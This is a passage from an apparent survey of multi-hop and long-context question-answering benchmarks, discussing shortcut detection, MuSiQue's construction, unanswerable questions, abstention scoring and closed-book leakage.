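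Stronger distractors did not fix the largest group in the table. For each question, Min and colleagues took 50 similar Wikipedia paragraphs and chose the eight that their model ranked as most likely to contain the answer. The model's score dropped to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after retraining on distractors of this kind. The new paragraphs had lowered one particular model's score without making the missing paragraph necessary. Adding many more paragraphs was not enough either, as the model still scored 53.1 with the two original paragraphs among 500 others.

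Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scores each sentence without seeing the others and picks the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random pick. On WikiHop, an earlier multi-hop dataset in which models choose from a list of candidate answers, it did so for 66.1%. These figures somewhat overstate how many questions can be answered from one sentence, because the model only has to pick the sentence, which may contain several candidate answers.

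One multi-hop question asks which city is home to the head office of the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of. A model is meant to first learn that the company is the Oberoi Group. But the sentence that places the group's head office in Delhi shares the words "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office" with the question, so a model can find it by matching words, without relying on the type of answer.

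Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by mixing each correct answer with nine random names from the paragraphs. A model that saw only the question and options got 68.0% right, and one that also saw the text got 70.0%. More plausible wrong options would have made guessing harder, but the experiment shows that a poorly designed answer format can make the text almost irrelevant, even when the questions are supposed to require two passages.

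### Disconnected reasoning

A model given only one paragraph can do well on HotpotQA, but this doesn't show how a model given all ten gets its answers. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi et al. (2020) tried to estimate how much of such a model's score requires combining facts. They call it disconnected reasoning when a model finds each fact separately, without using one to select or interpret another.

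In one example, the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to 1947. If no other passage gives a date of independence, a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began. It can also find the Cold War passage, because no other passage mentions the Cold War, and cite both passages as evidence. The answer and the evidence would both be correct even though the model never used the year to connect the two passages. Scoring a model's citations, as some benchmarks do, would not reveal this.

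To detect it, Trivedi and colleagues ask each question twice, removing a different supporting paragraph each time. They keep whichever of the two answers the model is more confident in and merge its two lists of evidence. If the result is right, the model didn't need to see both paragraphs together. For questions with more than two supporting facts, they try every way of dividing the facts into two groups and count a success on any of them. The part of a model's score that disconnected reasoning cannot explain is then

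connected = S_full − average of min(S_full, S_split)

where S_full is the score on a question with the complete context and S_split is the score of the merged result.

XLNet, a 2019 language model, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after the subtraction. Yang and colleagues' much simpler baseline model retained about as many. On a measure that combines answers with supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the baseline by 14 points, but only 3 points of that lead remained after the subtraction. Most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA between these two models could therefore have come from getting better at finding facts separately.

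The 17.5 points are better read as the part of XLNet's score that clearly depended on having both facts together. Trivedi and colleagues describe them as the points XLNet got by combining facts, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. The test shows what a model can do when a fact is missing. Given both facts, XLNet may well connect them even on questions it could have answered without doing so.

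The paper also acknowledges that the test is unfair to a model that already knows the missing fact. This matters much more today, because a current model knows, for example, that the Cold War began in 1947. If the passage about it is missing, the model can supply the year from memory and still connect it to India's independence. For such models, the test needs a closed-book score beside it.

The same weakness can occur in a long text, even when the two passages are 74,000 tokens apart, as in the novel with the anonymous letters. If Odile's typewriter is the only one in the book, a model can name her from the passage about the parcel label alone, without comparing the broken Rs. Adding a second character whose typewriter has an intact R would make that comparison necessary.

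### Composing questions by rule

Builders can also construct questions from smaller parts, which gives them more control over how the parts depend on each other. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, which combines Wikipedia text with Wikidata, a database of facts. It has 192,606 questions of four types. According to *ConRAG* (2026), one type uses a set of 28 logical rules to merge two relations into one, so that the father of someone's father becomes the paternal grandfather. The question asks for a person's paternal grandfather without mentioning the father, and the text states only who the person's father is and who that father's father is.

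Each question also comes with its reasoning path, written as facts such as "A, father, B" and "B, father, C". According to *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable* (2021), models have to predict this path as well as the answer and the supporting sentences. This is stricter than asking them to list two passages, because the path has to name the person who connects them. But a model can get the answer right without the path, so the requirement only helps if evaluators score it. The dataset's builders concluded that their questions ensure multi-hop reasoning, but later tests with one paragraph contradicted this.

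### How MuSiQue joins single-step questions

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) designed a set of questions to address the problem they had measured. They joined existing single-step questions only if the answer to one was needed in the next. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

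The single-step questions come from five Wikipedia-based datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. The builders first discarded questions that none of five trained models could answer even partly, since most of these were probably faulty. Two questions can form a pair if they come from different paragraphs and the answer to the first is a name that appears in the second. Software then checks that both mentions of the name refer to the same person or thing.

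The builders drop a pair if models can usually answer its opening question without the paragraph. They test the closing question by hiding the name that should come from the previous step. In the Namibian example, the question becomes "Who succeeded" followed by a blank, and the models also get the right paragraph and nine distractors. If they can still find the answer, the builders drop the pair. Only 26.5% of closing questions survived. Most ordinary single-step questions therefore contain enough other clues for a model to answer them without knowing whom or what they are about, which helps explain why so many HotpotQA questions fail.

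The surviving pairs can share a question, so the builders linked them into chains and branching structures of up to four questions. They divided the material so that no single-step question, answer or supporting paragraph in the training set appears in the test set. Each context has 20 paragraphs. To find distractors, the builders removed the connecting names from the single-step questions and used what was left to search only paragraphs that answer other questions in the collection. For the Namibian question, this should favour paragraphs about other people's successors. Finally, workers checked the connections and phrased each combination as one question. The benchmark has 24,814 questions, and a stricter version pairs each one with an unanswerable counterpart.

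The filter matters more as chains get longer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it answers a k-step question correctly by working through every step with probability p^k, which falls as k grows. For p = 0.9 and k = 4, this is about 0.66. If the model can guess the last step alone with probability 0.7, it does better by skipping the first three. A benchmark rewards working through the chain only if the probability of guessing the last step alone is below p^k.

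### Did the repair work?

To compare the three datasets, Trivedi and colleagues trained the same kinds of restricted models on 20,000 questions from each. The scores are answer F1:

| Who answered, and with what | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all paragraphs | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model, one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model, paragraphs without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
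| Model, question without paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Model trained for disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

MuSiQue has much lower shortcut scores than the other two. A model that never saw the question still scored 50.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so it must have learned from the paragraphs alone what the rule-based questions tend to ask.

Part of the difference arises because MuSiQue is harder overall for these models. With disconnected reasoning, the architecture behind the last row of the table scored about 38 on MuSiQue, which is 80% of the 47.3 it scored with the complete context. On 2WikiMultihopQA it scored 63.4, which is also 80% of its score with the complete context (79.5). Disconnected reasoning was therefore about as useful on both datasets, relative to what the model could do. MuSiQue's advantage is that it leaves more room above the score that disconnected reasoning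 can reach. A model of that time could have scored far above 38 only by connecting facts, while on HotpotQA disconnected reasoning alone came within 16 points of human performance.

The builders also left out parts of their method to see which ones mattered. Without the filter, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2 instead of 32.0, though some of the increase may be because a model, rather than people, phrased the questions for that version. With distractors from all of Wikipedia, it scored 41.7. How the builders separated training and test material had the largest effect. When they split the questions at random, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1, and a model that wasn't given the question scored 69.5, mostly by matching answers and paragraphs from its training data. A current language model tested without training on MuSiQue doesn't have this advantage, but it may already have learned the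 Wikipedia facts.

How well a filter of this kind works depends on the models that run it. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated it on the finished validation questions, with models trained on the finished training set, 21% of the closing questions failed. Stronger models would probably make more of them fail. Researchers still use the set. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates models on all 2,417 answerable validation questions. It also gives a model the single-step questions in order, inserting each earlier answer into the next question, which shows where in a chain the model goes wrong.

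### Chains through a novel

MuSiQue gives the model only 20 paragraphs per question. In *NovelHopQA*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of chained facts to extracts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens from 83 novels on Project Gutenberg. They wanted to vary the number of hops and the length of the text independently.

GPT-4o-mini suggests keywords for each book, such as a main character or a place, and the builders keep those that occur at least 50 times. They pick a paragraph that contains one of the keywords, and GPT-4o writes a question about it. The builders then take a second keyword from that paragraph and look for another paragraph that contains both keywords. GPT-4o rewrites the question so that it covers both paragraphs. Repeating these steps adds more hops, and the final set has 1,000 questions for each number of hops from one to four.

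The method links paragraphs that share words, whereas MuSiQue links questions by using the answer to one in the next. Two paragraphs can both mention Captain Ahab and a harpoon without containing facts that depend on each other. *BRIEF* (2024), which also has a language model compose multi-hop questions, warns that unless someone checks these questions, they can look complex but require only one source.

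As their main checks, Gupta and colleagues had seven models answer the questions from the chained paragraphs alone and asked students whether each sampled question needed exactly the intended number of steps. The students said about 95% did. But people had also judged 92% of sampled HotpotQA questions to be multi-hop, before Min and colleagues hid a paragraph and found otherwise. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether models could still answer with one paragraph of a chain hidden.

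The evidence-only scores, averaged over the seven models, can be compared with those on longer texts:

| Hops | Evidence only | 7 retrieved pieces | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 54.7% | 86.4% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 49.8% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 47.2% | 77.1% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 93.2% | 43.8% | 73.8% | 68.9% |

Most of the extra difficulty of multi-hop questions seems to come from locating more passages in a long text, and little of it from combining them. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, scores fell by only one point between one-hop and four-hop questions when the models were given just the evidence. They fell by nearly 13 points when the models also had to find the relevant paragraphs in the extracts. The researchers nevertheless conclude that multi-hop reasoning remains a core challenge. Answers also grow from an average of 4.6 words to 10.8,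 which gives a model more chances to leave something out. Four-hop questions still draw on very little of the book, since their evidence averages 917 tokens, about 1.4% of the shortest extracts.

The retrieval column covers seven 350-token pieces, chosen from the whole novel by their similarity to the question. These were enough to answer 44% of the four-hop questions. Either the search often found all four paragraphs, or some of the questions didn't require all four.

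Some printed examples point to the second explanation. In one four-hop question, a woman finds a map in an attic, follows it to a statue and takes a key from a compartment in the base. The question asks how she opens a pedestal under an oak tree "using the map, the statue clues, and the retrieved key". It lists the earlier steps, so a model doesn't have to discover them. Another question mentions a swollen river, silent frogs, sputtering lanterns and spinning compasses, then asks which four omens the villagers saw. The reference answer is those same four. No model got more than 2 of 100 four-hop questions right in the closed-book test, so questions that contain their own answers must be rare, or models must usually have declined to answer them without the text.

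The evidence-only filter has a problem too. Gupta and colleagues say they removed every question that any of the seven models got wrong. The weakest model missed at least 9% of the questions at each number of hops, so they should have removed at least 90 of each 1,000, but they report removing only 37 to 42. The final set probably contains questions that some models could not answer even from the evidence.

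### Chains written in code

*RECON* creates the connections between facts before the text is written, instead of searching for them in a finished text. A program invents a criminal, medical or financial case as a graph in which each finding depends on earlier events. For example, a fingerprint match depends on someone first finding the mug with the print on it. The program picks a path through the graph, turns it into a question and works out the answer. A language model then writes the events up as log entries, but isn't allowed to add or change facts. Each of the 24 case files has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. The questions about chains cover 3 to 10 steps. Neighbouring steps use different words and lie many entries apart, so a model can't easily get from one to the next by matching words.

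The evidence-only result is very different from NovelHopQA's. Two models averaged 17.8% with the complete case file and 38.4% with only the entries that support the answer. They averaged 58.9% when the same evidence came as structured data instead of prose. These averages cover all six of the benchmark's question types, not just chains, but they show that finding the evidence was only part of the difficulty. The questions are also hard for people. On a sample of 60 questions, given the relevant entries and some misleading ones, the majority answer from three students was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.7% for GPT-5.1 on the same material.

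The graph guarantees that one event depends on another in the program's version of the case, but a question may not make the model work out that dependence. Of the 336 chain questions, 144 ask the model to put events in order. Every log entry has a day and time, and the program never places an event before something it depends on. A model that finds the right entries could therefore sort them by time without understanding why one led to the next.

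Other RECON questions can't be answered by sorting events by time. One asks which conclusion fails after a detective smudges the fingerprints on a coffee mug. The fingerprint match fails, but the finding of cyanide in the mug still holds because it comes from a separate chemical test, so a model that discards everything connected with the mug will be wrong. As printed, though, the question mentions the smudged fingerprints, so common sense is enough to choose "Fingerprint matches" from the options. The printed chain question is also easy to guess, since only the right option sets out all ten steps. RECON's closed-book filter should have removed many questions like these.

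### Is a hop the same as a step?

NovelHopQA counts hops in paragraphs, MuSiQue in single-step questions and RECON in links in a graph, so their hop counts can't be compared directly. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) describes multi-hop questions as requiring reasoning over evidence scattered across different contexts. By that description, the number of hops depends on where the evidence is and may differ from the number of inferences.

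A HotpotQA comparison question asks whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. Answering it requires two paragraphs but three operations, because a reader has to count the members of each band and then compare the totals. The two counts don't depend on each other, so the reader can do them in either order. In a chain such as the Namibian one, the reader has to find the president before looking for the successor.

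Even within MuSiQue, questions with the same number of hops can differ in this way. One three-hop question asks when the establishment that McDonaldization is named after first opened in the country where Horndean is. The reader needs to learn that the establishment is McDonald's and that Horndean is in England, in either order, and then find the opening date, so the longest chain of dependent steps is two. Another three-hop question is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" A reader who has to get everything from the text needs three dependent steps: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Someone who already knows that Belfast is in the United Kingdom only needs to find out where Giles died.

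Some of the models in the MuSiQue paper may not have followed the steps in its questions. One system splits a question into single-step questions and answers them in turn. Its F1 fell from 57.9 on two-hop questions to 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop questions, as expected when errors accumulate. A model that answered directly scored about 42 on all three. It may have skipped to the last step, which is equally hard however many steps come before it. The flat scores don't prove this, but they are a reason to be cautious about using hop count to measure how much reasoning a model did.

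### Do composed questions sound natural?

Composed questions often describe things that a real person would name. One four-hop question in MuSiQue is about Napoleon's occupation of Vienna, but it identifies Vienna only as the place where a certain woman's mother died, and the woman only as the person who introduced Louis XVI style at court. Most people with an interest in the subject would ask when Napoleon occupied Vienna. MuSiQue limited the length of the single-step questions, encouraged workers to write briefly and let them use two sentences, but the substitution for Vienna is obvious however the question is worded. RECON's question about which statement "correctly summarizes the evidence trail" sounds like an exam, and NovelHopQA's recitals of earlier events are just as unlike ordinary speech.

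Some of this awkwardness comes from closing the shortcuts. People naturally tend to add details that help the listener, such as the word "satirical" in one HotpotQA question. It asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. Only one person in the context is known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without first identifying the author as Kurt Vonnegut. MuSiQue's filter would reject this question, but would keep one that asks only for a novel if the context mentions several authors who are each known for one.

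By removing helpful details, MuSiQue's filter makes its questions a better test of whether a model can connect facts, but less representative of what people ask. A MuSiQue score is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would answer everyday questions correctly. Qasper's questions are much more natural, but many need only a single paragraph, so it is hard to tell from a Qasper score whether a model can follow a chain of facts.

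## What do unanswerable questions add?

If every question in a benchmark has an answer in the text, guessing can only help a model's score. The model can name the most likely candidate without checking whether the text supports it. MuSiQue's filters make the right candidate harder to pick out, but a model still scores nothing for replying that it doesn't know. On an unanswerable question, every candidate is wrong, and a model earns the point only by abstaining (replying that the text doesn't answer the question).

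Suppose the pharmacist's typewriter is the only one mentioned in the novel about the anonymous letters, and a model answers "Odile Marsh" for that reason alone. The answer is marked correct. The builder then cuts the brother's remark and the passage in which the mayor notices the broken R, so nothing in the book links the letters to a typewriter. A model that had compared the two Rs now has nothing to compare, and should answer that the text doesn't contain enough evidence. The model that relied on there being only one typewriter will answer "Odile Marsh" again and be marked wrong.

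### Three ways to leave a question without an answer

One way to get unanswerable questions is to have people write them. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, combined the original SQuAD with over 50,000 unanswerable questions that workers had written to look like answerable ones. According to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), the workers saw a 25-paragraph article and an example. The best system at the time scored an F1 of 85.8 on the original questions. On the new mixture, it scored 66.3 and people scored 89.5. The scores on the mixture combine both kinds of question, so we can't tell from them how often the system invented an answer and how often it wrongly abstained.

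Question writers can leave clues in the wording that a question is unanswerable. They can easily write such a question by adding "never" to an answerable one or swapping a name. If many writers do this, a model can learn to abstain whenever it sees a negation. A benchmark builder can look for such clues by giving a model the questions without the text and asking which ones have no answer.

Changing the text instead of the question avoids this problem. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, started from questions about multi-page documents with tables and images. For most of their unanswerable items, they removed, corrupted or contradicted the evidence. For a few, they moved the question to a period that the document doesn't cover. They then counted how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained when the prompt warned it of consequences for wrong answers:

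| Change | Items | Model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence hidden, by masking text or removing pages | 354 | 86.4% |
| Evidence corrupted, for example by altering numbers | 196 | 71.4% |
| Question moved outside the document's period | 54 | 64.8% |
| Evidence contradicted, for example by a false caption | 85 | 37.6% |

A masked block or an absent page leaves a visible gap, so the model can detect that something is missing without working out whether the question needed it. This may be why the top row is so much higher than the bottom one. Madhusudhan and colleagues offer a similar explanation. A useful control would be to hide an irrelevant page in an answerable item and check whether the model still answers.

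The low figure for contradictions is harder to interpret. Some of these changes swap one currency or unit for another. If no other passage gives the original currency or unit, the document still contains an answer, and a careful reader would report it even though it is false. The researchers also detected abstention by searching each response for set phrases, so a model that pointed out the contradiction in other words may have received no credit.

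The third source is people who ask without knowing whether the text has an answer, as in Qasper. For *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), annotators sorted 800 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and TyDi QA, a similar multilingual dataset, by cause. Some are answered on a page that the dataset builders had not paired with the question. Others are too vague to interpret or rest on a false premise. In the first group, if the paired page is about a different subject, a model can abstain after noticing the mismatch, which takes much less reading than establishing that a page on the right subject omits one detail.

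### MuSiQue-Full's near twins

Trivedi and colleagues removed the clues in the wording by giving every MuSiQue question an unanswerable version with the same words. Their software randomly picks one of the single-step questions each is built from and makes sure its answer appears in none of the 20 paragraphs. It chooses the rest of the context as before, so the text still contains distractors on similar subjects. For "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", the unanswerable version might have no paragraph that names the first president but still include paragraphs about other people's successors.

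Each answerable question is scored together with its unanswerable twin. For each twin, the model first predicts whether the context is sufficient. If either prediction is wrong, the pair scores zero. Otherwise, the pair's score is the F1 of the model's answer to the answerable twin. A model that always answers therefore scores zero on every pair. A model given only the question also scores zero, because it has to make the same prediction for both twins.

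This combined set, MuSiQue-Full, is harder than the answerable questions alone. One model in the MuSiQue paper had an F1 of 47.3 on the answerable questions. If a model like this judged sufficiency correctly for 80% of contexts, independently of everything else, its score on pairs would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 47.3, or about 30.

Choosing the missing step at random makes this a test of the whole chain. Suppose a model answers four-step questions using only one of the four paragraphs. If the builder removes one of the four at random, the paragraph the model uses is missing in only a quarter of the pairs. In the other pairs, that paragraph is the same in the answerable and unanswerable versions, so the model fails one of them. More generally, a model that uses m of k paragraphs can pass at most m/k of the pairs, though it might get full marks under ordinary scoring.

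The actual procedure probably does not fully achieve this. A paragraph about Sam Nujoma's successor normally mentions Nujoma. If the software has to keep Nujoma's name out of the context, it must remove that paragraph as well as the one that identifies him as the first president. A model that skipped to the last step would then find nothing and could abstain correctly without following the chain.

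The labels also contain errors. One of the researchers judged 50 contexts by hand and agreed with the label on 45. If the other five labels are wrong, up to a fifth of the pairs could contain a mistake, since each pair has two labels.

### Why one score is not enough

Suppose a benchmark has 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable items, and a model gets one point for each right answer or justified abstention:

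| Model | Right answers, of 80 | Right abstentions, of 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, 80% accurate | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Abstains on 10 answerable and 15 unanswerable items, 80% accurate on the rest | 56 | 15 | 71 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Always answers, 89% accurate | 71 | 0 | 71 |

The cautious model in the second row loses 8 correct answers by abstaining on 10 answerable items, but gains 15 points on the unanswerable ones. Its total of 71 is the same as that of the model in the last row, which answers more of the answerable items correctly but never abstains. A lawyer searching contracts for a clause that may not exist would want to know which kind of model got the score of 71.

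The ranking also depends on how many unanswerable items the builder includes. If their share is u, and both models behave as in the first two rows, the average scores per item are:

always answers: 0.8 × (1 − u)

cautious: 0.7 × (1 − u) + 0.75 × u

The two models score the same when about 12% of the questions are unanswerable. If 10 of 100 questions are unanswerable, the model that always answers scores 72 and the other scores 70.5. If 50 are unanswerable, the model that always answers scores 40, below both the other model's 72.5 and the 50 that a model would get by always abstaining. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions don't change with the mixture.

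The same thing happens with real systems. On the document questions that Madhusudhan and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 63.8% of the answerable items right and abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable ones when it rated its confidence and the researchers treated low ratings as abstentions. When a second copy of the model checked its answers and could overrule them, the figures were 46.2% and 95.2%. The pooled scores over all 1,526 items were about 69% and 68%, even though the second system got over a quarter fewer answerable items right.

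Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, found equally large differences in the other direction. With 32,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air were both right on about 90% of questions about facts in a single document, so a benchmark with only those questions would have rated them about the same. But when asked about things the documents don't contain, Llama invented an answer 53% of the time and GLM 4.5 Air 6% of the time.

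### Proving that a long text has no answer

An annotator can mark a question as answerable after finding one passage that answers it, but has to check the entire text before marking it as unanswerable. A SQuAD paragraph takes under a minute to read, while the 100,000-token novel takes about five hours at 250 words a minute. After four hours of reading, an annotator may well miss the brother's remark.

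Deleting the labelled evidence doesn't remove this work, because the label may omit a passage such as the brother's remark. An overlooked passage gives the model an easier route to the right answer on an answerable item, but on a supposedly unanswerable one it makes the reference answer wrong, so a model that reads carefully enough to find the passage is marked wrong.

Madhusudhan and colleagues had two models try every altered item. They dropped an item if both models could answer it with a justification, kept it if both considered it unanswerable, and reviewed the rest by hand. Quality filtering removed 17% of the document items. The two models came from the same families as the ones under test, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. This filter tends to keep items that these models recognise as unanswerable, and it can't remove an answerable item if both models overlooked the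 passage that answers it. Three people also reviewed a sample of 200 document items.

Roig avoids the search by inventing the facts first. Templates turn a database of people, things and relationships into documents, so the builder knows everything in them. Some questions ask about something that appears in no document, and others about a detail that a particular document leaves out. The first kind is certain to be unanswerable, but a model can detect it just from the absence of a name. The second is closer to the hard case in a real contract or report, where the subject is present but one fact about it is missing. The published rate of invented answers combines the two kinds.

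A fact missing from the text may also still be in the model's memory. When collecting datasets with unanswerable questions for *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rejected a version of Natural Questions because many of its questions could be answered without any context. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) had the same problem in *Load-Bearing Context* with short puzzles from a British linguistics contest. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to translate others. The researchers deleted one example that contained a needed word and told three models from 2026 to reply "N/A" if the information was insufficient. The models rarely did, and their scores fell only slightly.

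Most questions in each puzzle didn't depend on the deleted example, so scores were unlikely to fall much. But Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well on some altered puzzles as on the originals, even though it had judged those altered puzzles unsolvable. It may have remembered the published puzzles, or worked out the missing word from related forms, which the researchers' test for missing information doesn't rule out.

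Some builders avoid these difficulties by leaving unanswerable questions out. An and colleagues removed Qasper's unanswerable questions when they built L-Eval. These questions were valid, unlike the faulty ones they removed from other datasets, because a reader of the paper had looked for an answer and found none. Without them, the benchmark doesn't penalize a model for inventing a plausible dataset name when the paper mentions none.

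Removing unanswerable questions also distorts comparisons between systems. An and colleagues noticed that models working from retrieved passages sometimes replied "I don't know" or "not mentioned" because the search had missed the right passage. Such a reply is accurate given the text the model received, but in a set where every question has an answer, it is scored the same as a made-up answer.

*MemoryDocDataSet* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps such questions and scores them separately. The benchmark combines invented conversations with court opinions bundled into documents of 20,000 to 50,000 tokens, and a fifth of its 1,000 questions are unanswerable or have a false premise. One asks what the confidentiality agreement signed on May 20 said about competition, although nobody signed one that day. The labels may be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and reference answers,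 but when the researchers had the same model check them, it accepted only about 55% of the answers across all question types, even though it was told to accept any answer consistent with the evidence under a reasonable reading.

### Do models that reason at length abstain less?

A model that works through a problem step by step might be expected to notice a missing step. Kirichenko and colleagues found the opposite. They tested 20 models, mostly from 2024, on 20 datasets that include SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and Qasper. Two of the models were versions of ordinary ones with extra training in reasoning, which allows a direct comparison:

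| Model | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| Same model with reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| Same model with reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1, a reasoning model | 80% | 66% |

In the two models, reasoning training raised accuracy by 3 and 5 points and lowered abstention by 20 and 28 points. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything but the final question from arithmetic problems, the models sometimes made up the missing quantities. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct final answers during training teaches models to commit to an answer.

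The test itself may have caused part of the drop. The researchers cut off the two models' reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and inserted the words "Final Answer", which encourages an answer more than an abstention. They didn't do this to the ordinary versions. OpenAI's o1, which they ran without this step, abstained almost as often as GPT-4o. In another family of models, a stage of training on problems with checkable answers lowered abstention by only one or two points. The averages also include questions about future events, moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, so they are weak evidence about how models read long texts.

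The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Madhusudhan and colleagues ran three models from 2025 on their document questions, first with a prompt that allowed abstention and then with one that warned of consequences for wrong answers:

| Model | Answerable, right | Unanswerable, abstained | Answerable, right, with warning | Unanswerable, abstained, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
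| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3% | 17.0% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | 2.0% | 61.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 58.2% | 3.6% | 59.8% | 37.9% |

With a different prompt, GPT-5's abstention score on the unanswerable questions rose from 2% to 53.5%, while its score on the answerable ones fell by less than 2 points. If it had only become more reluctant to answer, it would have abstained on both groups. Evidently it could already recognize many of the unanswerable questions but answered them anyway under the ordinary prompt. A low abstention score therefore reflects how a model interprets its instructions as well as what it can detect, and abstention scores can't be compared between benchmarks that use different prompts.

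### Invented answers in longer texts

Roig asked 35 open models the same kinds of questions over 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens of documents. The table gives the share of questions about missing information to which a model invented an answer, at whichever randomness setting gave the lowest rate:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | – |
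| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | – |

Roig writes in the paper's summary that the rate of invented answers nearly triples at 128,000 tokens and exceeds 10% for all models at 200,000. The near-tripling is for one model, GLM 4.5, whose rate started so low that it rose by only 2 percentage points. Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 invented more answers at the longer length and 7 invented fewer. Roig tested only 11 models at 200,000 tokens, and these did not include the five with the lowest rates at 32,000, so the 10% floor may not hold for better models. The study included no leading closed models.

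Of the 11 models that could take 200,000 tokens, 9 invented more answers at that length than at 128,000. GLM 4.6 was the worst case, and its accuracy over all question types also fell, from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 38% at 200,000. At that length the model was failing to handle the text in general, so its rate of invented answers is weak evidence of whether it could recognise a missing fact in a text it was able to read.

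## How do builders stop models from answering without the text?

A model that does well on the closed-book test may have memorized the text or the published test item, or it may have guessed from the question and its options. These problems need different fixes. A novel finished last week won't be in any model's training data, but a question about it is still easy if three of the four options are absurd. Writing better options does little if the model learned the plot in training, as with *Les Misérables*.

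### Questions without passages, and passages without questions

Kaushik and Lipton looked for such leaks in five reading tests in 2018. For the question-only version, they kept each question and its answer but replaced the passage with gibberish that had the candidate answers scattered through it. For the passage-only version, they kept the passage and the answer but attached a random question. These are some of their results with the reading models of the time:

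| Test | Complete item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story and the question is the next sentence with a word missing. There are ten candidate answers, so random guessing scores 10%, but a model given only the question scored 50.6%. When the missing word was a verb or a preposition, another model did slightly better without the passage than with it. The words around a gap are often enough to tell which preposition fits.

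Who-did-What and CNN both ask for a missing name in a news story. CNN's builders replaced every name with a neutral marker, and models shown only the question score much lower on it than on Who-did-What. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that models given the real names in Who-did-What had memorised facts about particular people. SQuAD provides no answer options, and a model that can't copy from the passage has almost no basis for an answer.

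These models were trained mainly on each test's own training questions, so most of their score without the passage came from patterns in the questions and answers. A current language model has also been trained on a large part of the web, so its score without the passage reflects both those patterns and what it learned from the web.

### What recent models answer closed-book

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions about United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. On questions about a single paragraph, the models averaged 73% with the report and 31% without it. With four options, guessing gives 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

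k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.31

and k is 0.08. The true share may be higher, because general knowledge can also point to a wrong option. Without the reports, models correctly gave 2030 as the target year for malaria. But they also fell back on the "2030 Agenda" when the question was about an initiative that started in 2016. On questions like the second, a model does worse than a guesser, which hides some of the answers it knows.

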